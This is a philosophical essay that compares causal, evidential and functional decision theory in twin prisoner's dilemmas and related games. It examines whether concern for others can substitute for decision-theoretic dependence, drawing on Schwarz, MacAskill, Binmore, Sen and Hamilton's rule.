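Selfish prisoners who follow CDT both confess. Schwarz keeps CDT and the prison sentences the same but changes what the prisoners want. He says that if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent becomes the dominant option. This is nearly right, but whether silence dominates depends on exactly how much she cares.

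### How much concern is enough

Let $w$ be Twinky's weight on her twin, which here means how bad a year in prison for the clone is for her, compared with a year of her own. She wants to keep her own years plus $w$ times the clone's years as low as possible:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Twinky stays silent** | 1 + *w* | 10 |
| **Twinky confesses** | 10*w* | 5 + 5*w* |

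A CDT agent compares the two entries in each column. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence adds one year to her sentence and takes nine off the clone's, so she prefers silence when $w$ is above 1/9. If the clone confesses, her silence adds five years to her sentence and takes five off the clone's, so she prefers silence only when $w$ is above 1.

At $w = 1$, the case Schwarz describes, silence is therefore only *weakly* dominant, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. If the clone stays silent, Twinky prefers silence because it gives a total of two years in prison rather than ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so she is indifferent. She has to care more about the clone than about herself for silence to be strictly better in both cases.

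Between 1/9 and 1, Twinky wants to do whatever the clone does. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, which are pairs of choices that neither player would want to depart from alone. One is mutual silence and the other is mutual confession. If $q$ is her probability that the clone will stay silent, then silence is better for her when

$$q(1+w) + 10(1-q) < 10wq + (5+5w)(1-q),$$

which simplifies to

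$$q > \frac{5(1-w)}{4(1+w)}.$$

She has to be more than 75% sure of the clone when $w = 1/4$, and about 42% sure when $w = 1/2$.

Her own deliberation affects $q$, because she knows that the clone reasons as she does. Suppose that $w = 1/2$ and she starts out thinking that the clone is 50% likely to stay silent. Silence looks better, so she leans towards it. She notices this, infers that the clone is probably leaning the same way, and finds silence even more attractive. But if she had started with $q$ at 30%, the same process would have led her to confess. Two CDT twins who care about each other a fair amount can therefore both confess and get five years because each started out thinking that the other would probably confess.

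This process has the opposite effect in Death in Damascus, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A man knows that Death has correctly predicted which city he will be in tomorrow. If he follows CDT, expecting to stay in Damascus makes him want to flee to Aleppo, and expecting to flee makes him want to stay. His expectations undermine each plan, whereas Twinky's reinforce whichever plan she starts to favour.

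An FDT agent with an exact clone compares only mutual silence, at $1 + w$, with mutual confession, at $5 + 5w$. Silence is better by $4(1+w)$, so the choice matters more to her the more she cares about the clone, but she stays silent whether $w$ is zero, a half or one, and whatever she expected at the start.

Much less concern is enough in the million-dollar game. If the twin cooperates, the advantage of cooperating for a CDT agent with weight $w$ is

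$$(1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000w) - 1{,}001{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000w - 1{,}000.$$

If the twin defects, it is

$$1{,}001{,}000w - (1{,}000 + 1{,}000w) = 1{,}000{,}000w - 1{,}000.$$

The two results are the same because cooperating always costs the agent a thousand dollars and always gives her twin a million. So she cooperates once $w$ exceeds 0.001, the same figure that $r$ had to exceed for a selfish agent. This means she only has to value a dollar for her twin at more than a tenth of a cent. Cooperation is then strictly dominant, so she cooperates whatever she expects her twin to do.

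How much concern a designer must build in depends heavily on the game. An agent with $w = 0.1$ would give up a thousand dollars for her twin, but in Twinky's position she would confess even if she were certain her clone would stay silent.

### Where concern doesn't help

In Newcomb's problem, only the player can gain anything, so caring about others makes no difference. Schwarz accepts that his caring CDT agent would still take both boxes, but he doesn't think this matters much to a designer, because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

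Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb problems are common, and cite Lewis in support. But Lewis's common cases were prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike, and these involve another person to care about. So Schwarz can agree with Lewis that Newcomb problems are common and still say that concern for others would lead people to cooperate in most of them.

Concern is less useful when one person's sacrifice achieves nothing by itself. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent has to decide whether to spend \$1,000 to get into a voting booth. She will receive \$1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. Suppose all ten are in the same position. A selfish CDT agent votes if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine will. If she gave each of the others a weight of $w$, the chance would only have to exceed

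$$\frac{0.001}{1 + 9w},$$

or one in ten thousand if she cared about everyone equally. But if she is sure that somebody will stay at home, her vote would help no one, and she won't cast it however large $w$ is. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike do vote, and the paper says that they do so "not out of altruism" but because each expects the others to reason symmetrically.

An exchange in the comments under Schwarz's post produced a harder case for him. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, and they all know that they have the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case diverting the plane would be better than going on. Each pilot can reason that her vote makes no difference if the other two agree, and that if they disagree, something has probably gone wrong and she should vote to divert. So voting to divert is never worse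 and sometimes better, and three CDT pilots who reason like this will divert every flight.

Schwarz finds it intuitive that the pilots should vote to go on, as EDT recommends, whereas CDT seems to disagree. He calls this perplexing at first glance and says the case looks like a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up. Making the pilots care more about each other wouldn't help, since the story doesn't depend on their wanting different things. The example therefore shows that shared goals don't always remove the disagreement between CDT and its rivals. Schwarz also suspects that FDT might do even worse than CDT at flying a plane, because it evaluates an act by considering situations with a different past.

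### Solving the problem or replacing it

Heighn, who defended FDT in a reply to Schwarz, objects that changing the utility function doesn't solve the twin dilemma, because the story specifies what the prisoners want. If Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, the payoffs are different and she faces a different problem, which CDT happens to get right. Heighn compares this to chess, where the computer Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov by making legal moves and couldn't do it by defining the opening position as a win.

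Heighn also finds the changes ad hoc, because Twinky needs concern for her clone while Donald, another of Schwarz's characters, needs something quite different. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. Caring about Stormy wouldn't protect him, so Schwarz gives him enough pride that he would rather ruin them both than pay. Stormy knows this and leaves him alone.

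Schwarz replied that changing the decision problem was the point of the new utility function. He thinks that in many realistic situations, agents who care about others tend to do better *for themselves* than egoists do. If he were building an agent to do well for itself, he would therefore give it concern for others instead of FDT. He also withdrew the word "insane" for FDT's advice in the twin case. He now called the case tricky, though he still thought the advice was wrong.

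Heighn is right that the question in the original story is what a selfish Twinky should do once she is in the cell. Telling her that she would have stayed silent if she had loved her clone doesn't help her decide. Schwarz also answers that question, and he says she should confess. His proposal answers a designer's question about what kind of agent to build, and a designer can choose what the agent wants.

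The two questions can have different answers even for someone who follows CDT throughout. Suppose a selfish CDT agent knows that she is about to be copied and will then play the million-dollar game against her copy. Someone offers her a pill that would make her care about the copy with a weight of 0.01. If she takes it before the copying, both players will care about each other and cooperate, and she will get \$1,000,000 instead of \$1,000, so under CDT she should take it. If the offer comes after the copying, the pill would affect only her. It would cost her \$1,000 whatever her copy does, so by her present selfish standards she should refuse.

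Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar asymmetry in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would gladly bind herself to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. They see this as a sign that something is wrong with CDT, since an FDT agent needs no commitment. A causal decision theorist can answer that only a commitment made before the prediction can affect it, because the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses.

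In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill makes the same distinction more generally, between a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes a choice correct, and a *decision procedure*, the method used to choose. In chess the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about when to bring out the queen. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and dispositions. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He adds that this verdict about the act assumes the other player will use the money poorly. Otherwise, an agent who wants to do good might have a reason to cooperate even under CDT.

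MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator are that dilemmas recur, that past cooperation brings new opportunities, and that other people can often tell what sort of person one is. None of these applies to a single game between twins in separate rooms. A different reason does apply if someone is choosing the character that both twins will have, as with the pill. But even then, MacAskill's cooperator acts irrationally by CDT's standard whenever she cooperates in a one-off game. Schwarz's caring agent avoids this because her new wants make cooperating the right act by that standard.

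James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, thinks this convenience isn't worth what we lose by it. He compares thought experiments to automated software tests. A decision theory takes in a problem and returns a strategy, which is scored by the problem's rules. The theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. If we can repair a failure by adding something to the utility function, he argues, we lose the distinction between goals and strategies, and any standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz replies that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails all the tests in his post.

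James's worry is justified if we let the utility function change while we are grading a decision rule, because we could then make almost any choice look best by adding a desire to make it. The worry doesn't apply to a designer who compares agents with different wants by one fixed measure of success, such as the years that Twinky herself spends in prison. The designer's measure is separate from the agent's utility function, so Twinky may stay silent partly for her clone's sake even though her designer gave her that concern only to shorten Twinky's own sentence.

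### What counts as doing better

We can say that FDT "gets more utility" than CDT only if we compare them using the same utility function. The following table shows what happens when several kinds of Twinky each play against an exact clone. The last column gives her own years plus $w$ times the clone's, so she prefers lower numbers.

| Agent | Weight *w* | Choice | Years she serves | Weighted years |
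|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | confess | 5 | 5 |
| FDT | 0 | stay silent | 1 | 1 |
| CDT | 0.5 | depends on her expectations | 1 or 5 | 1.5 or 7.5 |
| FDT | 0.5 | stay silent | 1 | 1.5 |
| CDT | 1 | stay silent, unless sure that the clone will confess | 1 | 2 |
| FDT | 1 | stay silent | 1 | 2 |

The selfish FDT agent and the two agents who care fully about their clones all serve one year. The caring agents have higher totals in the last column only because they count two people's sentences, so ranking all six agents by that column would make the selfish FDT agent appear to do twice as well as they do. In the million-dollar game, the same mistake would favour the caring agents, who would score \$2,000,000 to the selfish agent's \$1,000,000 for the same outcome.

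The fair comparisons are between agents with the same $w$, or between all six by the years that Twinky serves. When $w$ is held fixed, FDT saves a selfish agent four years, but an agent with $w = 1$ gains nothing from FDT unless she was certain that her clone would confess. In the million-dollar game, FDT's advantage disappears once $w$ passes 0.001. When all six are compared by years served, a selfish FDT agent and a CDT agent who cares fully about her clone do equally well. Schwarz can therefore offer one as a substitute for the other, which he could not do if following FDT already meant caring about one's twin.

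But fixing the utility function doesn't settle which theory performs best. Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He suspects that finding one would be about as hard as finding the right decision theory, because each plausible metric corresponds to a plausible theory. Heighn answers that the utilities in the story are a clear measure of performance in the twin dilemma. The FDT twins serve one year each, and the CDT twins serve five each.

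Nobody disputes those sentences, but a measure of performance must also specify which cells of the table to compare, and the theories disagree about that. If we compare the average results of cooperators and defectors who play against exact twins, cooperators do better. Defectors do better if we compare each player's result with what she would have got had she chosen differently and her twin had not. The first measure favours EDT's way of evaluating acts, and the second favours CDT's. An FDT theorist would instead ask how the players would have done if their shared decision function had given the other output. That measure agrees with the first one here, but not in cases like the smoking lesion.

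All these measures use Heighn's utilities, so the reply does not refute Oesterheld's point. Clifton and a co-author likewise argue that "winning" gives very little guidance in choosing between CDT, EDT and logical decision theories, the family to which FDT belongs. They think that however we understand the word, we either count a very wide range of decisions as rational or take some further objective for granted.

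A joke theory in *Decision Theory Anti-realism* helps show why the sides talk past each other. Floating Decision Theory agrees with CDT except when someone has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor, where it recommends floating gently to the ground. Anyone would prefer to float, but the theory deserves no credit because floating isn't an option. A defender of FDT could likewise say that winning \$1,001,000 against an exact twin isn't an option, and Lewis could say the same about choosing what the other prisoner does.

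Yudkowsky and Soares try to limit the comparison to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better. If it is causal, neither Newcomb's problem nor the twin dilemma is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box in the first case and on the other prisoner in the second.

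Fairness is hard to define even for people who favour FDT, as a footnote in the original paper shows. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to her and would rather compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another. They also acknowledge that they don't yet know what it formally means for a decision theory to be optimal.

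MacAskill adds that the paper uses "utility achieved" sometimes for what followers of a theory get, sometimes for what an agent would average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes for what she gets in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks the most common meaning is roughly what an agent would achieve over her lifetime by following the theory. The best theory by that measure depends on the world she lives in. For example, he would hope that his child followed a different theory in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake.

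In a comment on the essay, the researcher Abram Demski offers a more exact standard for UDT, under which an agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own prior beliefs. Demski says this standard is clear for single-player problems but doesn't deal with multiplayer games or logical uncertainty. The twin dilemma involves both. Demski also proposes that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they handle that whole process.

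The natural way to test agents in the twin dilemma is to copy an agent and put the two in separate rooms. In the million-dollar game, selfish FDT agents then earn more than selfish CDT agents, but CDT agents with $w = 0.01$ earn exactly as much as the FDT agents.

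## Strangers, enemies and bystanders: telling concern from dependence

A selfish FDT agent and a CDT agent who cares a little about her twin both cooperate in the million-dollar game and leave with a million dollars, so an observer who sees only that game can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, we have to change the game in ways that matter to only one of them.

### One condition for both agents

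Write $b$ for the \$1,000,000 that a player gives the other by cooperating, and $c$ for the \$1,000 she gets for herself by defecting. Suppose the agent cooperates instead of defecting. She gives up $c$, but the other player is now more likely to cooperate, by $r$, which is worth $rb$ to her on average. Her own expected money therefore changes by $rb - c$. The other player gains $b$ from the agent's cooperation and is more likely, by $r$, to have given up a $c$ of her own, so her expected money changes by $b - rc$. The agent values each of those dollars at $w$, so she should cooperate when

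$$(rb - c) + w(b - rc) > 0.$$

With $w = 0$ this gives the threshold for $r$ that we found for selfish twins, and with $r = 0$ it gives the threshold for $w$ that we found for caring ones.

The value of $r$ depends on the decision rule. Under CDT it is always zero, even for an exact twin. EDT and FDT can give different values when players match for reasons such as a shared upbringing.

We can also write the condition as

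$$b(r + w) - c(1 + rw) > 0,$$

which stays the same if we swap $r$ and $w$. This is why the two thresholds were equal. A selfish FDT agent facing a near-twin with $r = 0.5$ rates cooperation \$499,000 above defection, and so does a CDT agent with $w = 0.5$. Raising or lowering the stakes doesn't help an observer, because both agents switch to defection at exactly the same ratio of $c$ to $b$. The observer has to change the dependence and leave the concern alone, or the other way round.

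(The symmetry holds because each player's choice adds fixed amounts to the payoffs. It fails with Twinky's prison sentences. There, a selfish FDT agent with $r = 0.5$ expects 3.25 years if she stays silent and 3.75 if she confesses, so she stays silent. A CDT agent with $w = 0.5$ confesses if she is pessimistic enough about her clone.)

### Strangers

If the other player is a stranger whose decision has no connection with the agent's, rather than a twin, then $r = 0$. A selfish FDT agent now defects, because cooperating is \$1,000 worse for her. A CDT agent who gives the stranger's payoff a weight of 0.5 cooperates, because she values cooperating \$499,000 more than defecting. An FDT agent with the same concern also cooperates, since the two theories assign the same values to each option when the decisions are independent.

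Someone who thinks that FDT builds in concern could reply that the concern is specifically for twins, not strangers. A better test uses a twin who has no choice to make. Suppose that only the agent has a button, and that both of them always knew who would have it. She can keep \$1,000, or press the button and give it up so that her exact twin receives \$1,000,000. If the agent is selfish, the \$1,000 is now the only thing she wants that depends on her decision function, so under FDT she keeps it. A CDT agent with $w = 0.5$ presses the button.

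The twin is as much like the agent as she was before, and the million would do her just as much good. An agent who cared about her for being a twin would still have that reason to press the button. (The condition about what they always knew is necessary. If a coin toss had decided who got the button, a policy of pressing it might have made the agent rich when the toss went the other way.)

### Enemies

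Suppose the exact twins in the original game dislike each other. Each has $w = -0.5$, so a dollar for the other bothers her as much as losing fifty cents. Each values mutual cooperation at \$1,000,000 minus \$500,000, or \$500,000, and mutual defection at \$1,000 minus \$500, or \$500. They should therefore cooperate under FDT. Under CDT they should defect, by a margin of \$501,000, because a hostile CDT agent counts her twin's million as a \$500,000 loss on top of the \$1,000 she gives up by cooperating.

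The hostile FDT agent is still hostile to her twin when she cooperates. If she were the only one with a button, she would keep her thousand dollars, and she would pay up to \$500,000 to stop anyone else from giving her twin the million. She cooperates in the twin game because she can't get her own million without her twin getting one too.

Her dislike still affects what she does. Selfish players only need to match slightly more than half the time for cooperation to be the better choice, but these enemies need $r$ to be above about 0.501, which means matching slightly more than 75% of the time. If $w$ falls below –1, even exact twins who follow FDT defect, because each would be more upset by the other's million than pleased by her own. Her attitude toward the other player is part of her utility function, and FDT determines which action she should take given that attitude.

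### Bystanders

Suppose next that mutual cooperation costs a bystander \$10 million. The selfish FDT agent's own payoffs don't change, so she still cooperates. She and her twin together gain \$1,998,000 compared with mutual defection, while the bystander loses about five times as much. Two sellers who agree to keep their prices high also cooperate in this sense, at their customers' expense.

An FDT agent who gave the bystander a weight of $v$ and her twin no weight would compare $1{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000{,}000v$ with \$1,000. She would defect if $v$ exceeded 0.0999, meaning that she valued a dollar of the bystander's at about ten cents or more. Because a benevolent agent defects in this version, the twin game can't be a test of general benevolence.

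The case is more awkward for a benevolent CDT agent. Suppose she gives both her twin and the bystander a weight of 0.5. The bystander loses money only if both players cooperate, so if she thinks her twin will cooperate with probability $q$, the advantage of cooperating is

$$499{,}000 - 5{,}000{,}000q.$$

She wants to cooperate if $q$ is below about 10% and to defect if it is higher. But her twin reasons as she does, so settling on either choice gives her a reason to switch, as in Death in Damascus. A benevolent FDT agent defects because it compares only the two matching outcomes, minus \$3,500,000 for mutual cooperation and \$1,500 for mutual defection.

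The following table gives the advantage of cooperating in the cases where the bystander has no weight:

| Case | *r* | *w* | Under FDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish exact twins | 1 | 0 | \$999,000: cooperate | –\$1,000: defect |
| Exact twins who care | 1 | 0.5 | \$1,498,500: cooperate | \$499,000: cooperate |
| Exact twins who dislike each other | 1 | –0.5 | \$499,500: cooperate | –\$501,000: defect |
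| Selfish agent, unconnected stranger | 0 | 0 | –\$1,000: defect | –\$1,000: defect |
| Caring agent, unconnected stranger | 0 | 0.5 | \$499,000: cooperate | \$499,000: cooperate |
| Selfish exact twins, bystander loses \$10 million | 1 | 0 | \$999,000: cooperate | –\$1,000: defect |

The CDT column changes only when $w$ does. The FDT column changes with either $r$ or $w$.

The ten-voter election from Yudkowsky and Soares allows a similar check. Suppose one voter can't receive the million-dollar prize, but the others still need her vote to get theirs. If she is selfish and follows FDT, she stays at home to save the \$1,000 that voting costs, and nine people who reason as she does each lose the chance of a million dollars. A CDT agent who was sure that the others would vote would also vote, for their sake, if she valued a dollar for each of them at more than about a hundredth of a cent of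 her own money.

In another of their examples, the "voters" are one woman on different days, so there is nobody else to care about. Getting fit is worth \$1,000,000 to her, but it takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping any one of them is worth \$1,000. If she follows CDT, she never goes, because today's session is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. If she follows FDT, she treats this week's decision and next week's as the same decision, so she goes.

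### Changing only one twin

It matters that the enemy test made both twins hostile. Under FDT, the utility function is part of the decision function's input, so changing what only one twin wants would give the twins different inputs. If we made that change to one of two selfish twins who cooperate, the other could easily stop cooperating for this reason, even if she had never cared about her twin as she used to be.

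Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion shows how this works. The agent's beliefs $P$ include the variable V, which must be calculated from a utility function. If she has the lesion, which makes smoking worth \$1,000 to her, her inputs are $P_S$. If she doesn't, they are $P_R$. The graph therefore contains two separate outputs, $\text{FDT}(\underline{P_S}, \underline{G})$ and $\text{FDT}(\underline{P_R}, \underline{G})$, and the lesion determines which one controls her action.

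When the agent with the lesion considers smoking, she sets only the output for $P_S$. The rule is the same on both sides of the graph, but changing this output doesn't change the other, which stays at whatever probability $q$ she already gave to smoking in that case. Since she doesn't know whether she has the lesion, she doesn't know whether the output she is setting controls her act. If she thinks the probability that it does is $p$, the advantage of smoking is $p \times \$1{,}000$.

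The same thing can happen to twins. If we make only one of them hostile, they no longer run the decision function on the same inputs, as if we had given one of the two calculators a different sum. For the other twin, $r$ may then drop from 1 to 0. If it does, she defects because their decisions are no longer linked, even though $w$ is still zero.

Twins who want different things can still have linked decisions. The argument about twins in a red room and a blue room suggests that the link survives if swapping labels throughout turns one computation into the other. The link between selfish twins already depends on this, since each wants money in a different account. But relabelling can't turn a selfish player into a hostile one, because the two assign different utilities to the outcomes. Their decisions might still be linked through something more general that they share, but how strongly is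 part of the unsolved problem of finding FDT's graph. A fair test avoids this difficulty by changing both twins in the same way and letting both know about it, since their beliefs are also inputs to the computation.

### Players who want unlike things

Players with no shared goals can still face a prisoner's dilemma. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky complains that the usual story is "fake" because it asks people to pretend they don't care about the other prisoner. People can't stop caring on demand. Many prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, so the payoffs in the table are wrong for them.

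His replacement has four billion people dying of a disease that only "substance S" can cure. The other player is a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an agent that wants only more paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain. It can use the same substance to make them. The two have never dealt with each other before and never will again. The payoffs are:

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
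|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here it seems right to defect even against a player who cooperates, since a billion lives matter more than two paperclips. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This is a dilemma even if nobody says how many paperclips a life is worth because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs.

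The example removes almost all concern for the other player, so it helps isolate the effect of dependence. The maximizer's cooperation is worth two billion lives to the humans, and their own defection is worth one billion. If they give paperclips no weight, cooperating gains them $2r - 1$ billion lives, so under FDT they should cooperate only if $r$ is above 0.5. They would have to expect the maximizer's choice to match theirs more than 75% of the time, and to match because of the dependence between the two choices. If they did, they would give up a sure billion lives and let the maximizer have its paperclips purely to save more people.

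It is unclear whether $r$ could be that high. The payoffs in billions of lives and in paperclips follow the same pattern of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two programs that differed only in whether they counted lives or paperclips might pass the relabelling test. Yudkowsky allows the human side to be an AI with humane values, which makes such a pair at least conceivable. An ordinary human committee would have much less reason to think that its deliberations matched the maximizer's. Yudkowsky leaves the choice open in the essay, but when a reader agreed that we should defect, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

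The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the entries in a payoff table should already reflect everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. Most textbooks say this, but most students still misunderstand it. Yudkowsky agreed with the definition but argued that telling people about it, like telling a jury to ignore hindsight, does little unless the example gives them payoffs they really feel.

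A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* worked out what the definition implies for people who do care about each other. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. If each player counts the other's gains half as much as her own, a lone defector must gain 10 in material terms while the cooperator loses 5. If they count each other's gains a third as much, the defector must gain 7.5 while the cooperator loses 2.5. If they count them equally, no material payoffs can produce this table, because the players then value every outcome alike and no outcome can be worth 5 to one and 0 to the other.

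So caring people can face a true prisoner's dilemma, but the material temptation has to be much larger. The million-dollar game stops being one once $w$ exceeds 0.001. A CDT agent with $w = 0.5$ values mutual cooperation at \$1,500,000 and exploiting her twin at only \$1,001,000. The selfish and hostile FDT agents still value exploiting their twins more than mutual cooperation. Both cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma, whereas the caring CDT agent cooperates in a game that is a prisoner's dilemma only in its dollar payoffs.

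A player can also be outside the dilemma without caring about anyone. In *Intuitions about utilities*, a self-described layperson recalls a classroom game played for chocolates. The writer's group kept cooperating while nearly every other group defected, until a teammate seized the envelope. The writer puzzled over this cooperation for a decade and once thought it might have been altruism, but now thinks that looking virtuous in front of the class was worth more than a chocolate.

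### If utilities are only a record of choices

All these tests assume that we can say what an agent wants before we see how she plays. Some economists reject this assumption. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, choice comes first and a preference ordering is just a formal way of representing it. If that is right, a selfish agent who cooperates with her twin may be a contradiction in terms.

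In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), the game theorist Ken Binmore calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes and criticizes the argument behind this confidence. Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If he would defect, we write a larger number in his cell for defecting than for cooperating. If he would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, we write a larger number for defecting in that case too. His choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve, so if he is consistent he will defect whatever he guesses about her. If he cooperates after all, we must have written the wrong numbers, and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

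This would settle the dispute about FDT by definition. An agent who cooperated with her twin couldn't have had own-money utility, so adopting FDT would indeed come with a change in what she values.

But we can put Binmore's two questions to the selfish FDT agent. Suppose we replace her twin with a machine, set by someone who made no prediction about her. If the machine is set to "cooperate", she defects and takes \$1,001,000 rather than \$1,000,000. If it is set to "defect", she also defects and takes \$1,000 rather than nothing. By Binmore's own procedure, her payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, yet she cooperates when she plays against her twin.

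Binmore's argument goes wrong in moving from what she would do if she knew the other player's choice to what she will do when she doesn't know it. That step is safe if the other player's choice has nothing to do with her decision, but CDT and FDT disagree about whether this condition holds for an exact twin. Binmore's argument therefore needs the dominance argument as a premise and can't be used to support it.

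Lehtinen reaches part of this conclusion without discussing FDT. He points out that a player who already knows the other's move is in a different game. If we may appeal to choices in that game, he argues, we may as well ask Adam to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose cooperation. Lehtinen intends this as a reductio ad absurdum, but an FDT theorist would say that it correctly describes the choice exact twins face.

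Lehtinen himself thinks players should defect, because he finds dominance compelling. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, he calculates that defecting is worth $2p + 2$ and cooperating $2p + 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the other player cooperates. He uses the same $p$ in both sums, which assumes that $r = 0$. If $r = 1$, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2.

Players also have preferences they could never reveal by playing. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. He would rather she accepted than refused, but he can't choose between those outcomes, because the choice is hers. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, makes the same point about the dilemma. Each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but she can't select them by her own move.

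In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen also attacked the link between choice and welfare, by distinguishing *sympathy* from *commitment*. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, and their suffering lowers your welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's claim that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Someone may therefore cooperate without expecting any benefit from it, even a warm feeling.

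Sen's point defeats any attempt to infer a person's welfare from her choices. It is weaker against Binmore, who replies that sympathy and commitment both belong in the payoffs. He is right if a utility function covers everything an agent wants, all things considered. But Sen's distinction suggests another possible explanation for cooperation. A CDT agent might cooperate because she refuses to take advantage of anyone who cooperates with her. She would also keep her thousand dollars in the one-sided button test, because her twin has done her no favor to return, so these two cases don't distinguish her from a selfish FDT agent.

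She gives herself away with a stranger who has already cooperated and who couldn't have predicted what she would do. The selfish FDT agent takes the extra thousand, and the committed agent leaves it. Three cases are then enough to tell four kinds of agent apart:

| Agent | Exact twin | Only she has a button | Stranger who has already cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, CDT | defects | keeps the money | defects |
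| Selfish, FDT | cooperates | keeps the money | defects |
| Cares about others (*w* = 0.5), CDT | cooperates | gives it up | cooperates |
| Won't exploit a cooperator, CDT | cooperates if she expects her twin to | keeps the money | cooperates |

Economists have used the same approach on real people. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, studied a version in which one player moves before the other. According to the 2017 working paper, each subject chose a move as first player and a response, as second player, to each possible first move. Subjects then stated their beliefs about how others would respond. Using these choices and beliefs, the researchers found clear differences in how well various models of social and moral preferences explained the results.

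The experiment supports the general method but doesn't test FDT, because it compared different utility functions and didn't vary how far one player's decision depended on another's. To vary this with people, an experimenter would have to find pairs who reason alike and convince them that they do. It would be much easier with copies of a program.

The inference from several cases also assumes that an agent's wants and her decision rule stay the same from case to case. A determined defender of the concern theory could reject this assumption and say that the FDT agent's $w$ varies. Binmore has a good answer to this, in a passage that Lehtinen quotes. He grants that we can fit a "social utility function" to people who cooperate in a single dilemma, but asks what the point is if it doesn't predict how they will play in other games. The weight fitted to the selfish FDT agent has to be above 0.001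 when her twin has a choice to make, and at most 0.001 when the same twin has none. It also has to fall if the experimenter tells her that the other player's moves now come from a coin. The fitted weight changes whenever $r$ does, even though nothing has happened to the twin that would matter to someone who cared about her.

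## Relatives and players who ask "what if everyone did this?"

Biologists have long used a weight that depends in this way on the link between two individuals. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an act that costs an animal some offspring and gives a relative extra ones. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

$$rb > c,$$

where $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, $c$ is the number the helper gives up, and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling has to bring more than twice what it costs.

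A selfish FDT agent cooperates with a near-twin on the same condition, with $r$ as the strength of dependence. A CDT agent who weights a stranger's money by $r$ also cooperates on that condition. Biologists have interpreted relatedness both ways, as a correlation between what relatives do and as one relative's concern for the other.

### Correlation or concern

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, imagine a large population of asexual organisms that meet in pairs. Some are helpers and some are not, and offspring inherit their parent's type. Relatedness is the probability that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the probability that a non-helper's partner is. We calculated the strength of dependence between twins as the same kind of difference.

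Everyone whose partner is a helper gains $b$, and every helper loses $c$. Helpers therefore do better than non-helpers by $rb - c$ on average, and they spread when this is positive. Their advantage comes from receiving more help, so they don't have to care about their partners.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2002) points out in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* that this is how EDT evaluates acts, with offspring in place of utility. If pairs form at random, we can calculate a strategy's average payoff from how common each strategy is in the population. Otherwise, we need to know how common each strategy is among the partners of those who use the strategy we're evaluating. This second calculation has the same form as expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT. It doesn't matter why helpers meet helpers. Hamilton himself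 noted that they might be related, recognize each other, or carry a gene that also affects where they settle.

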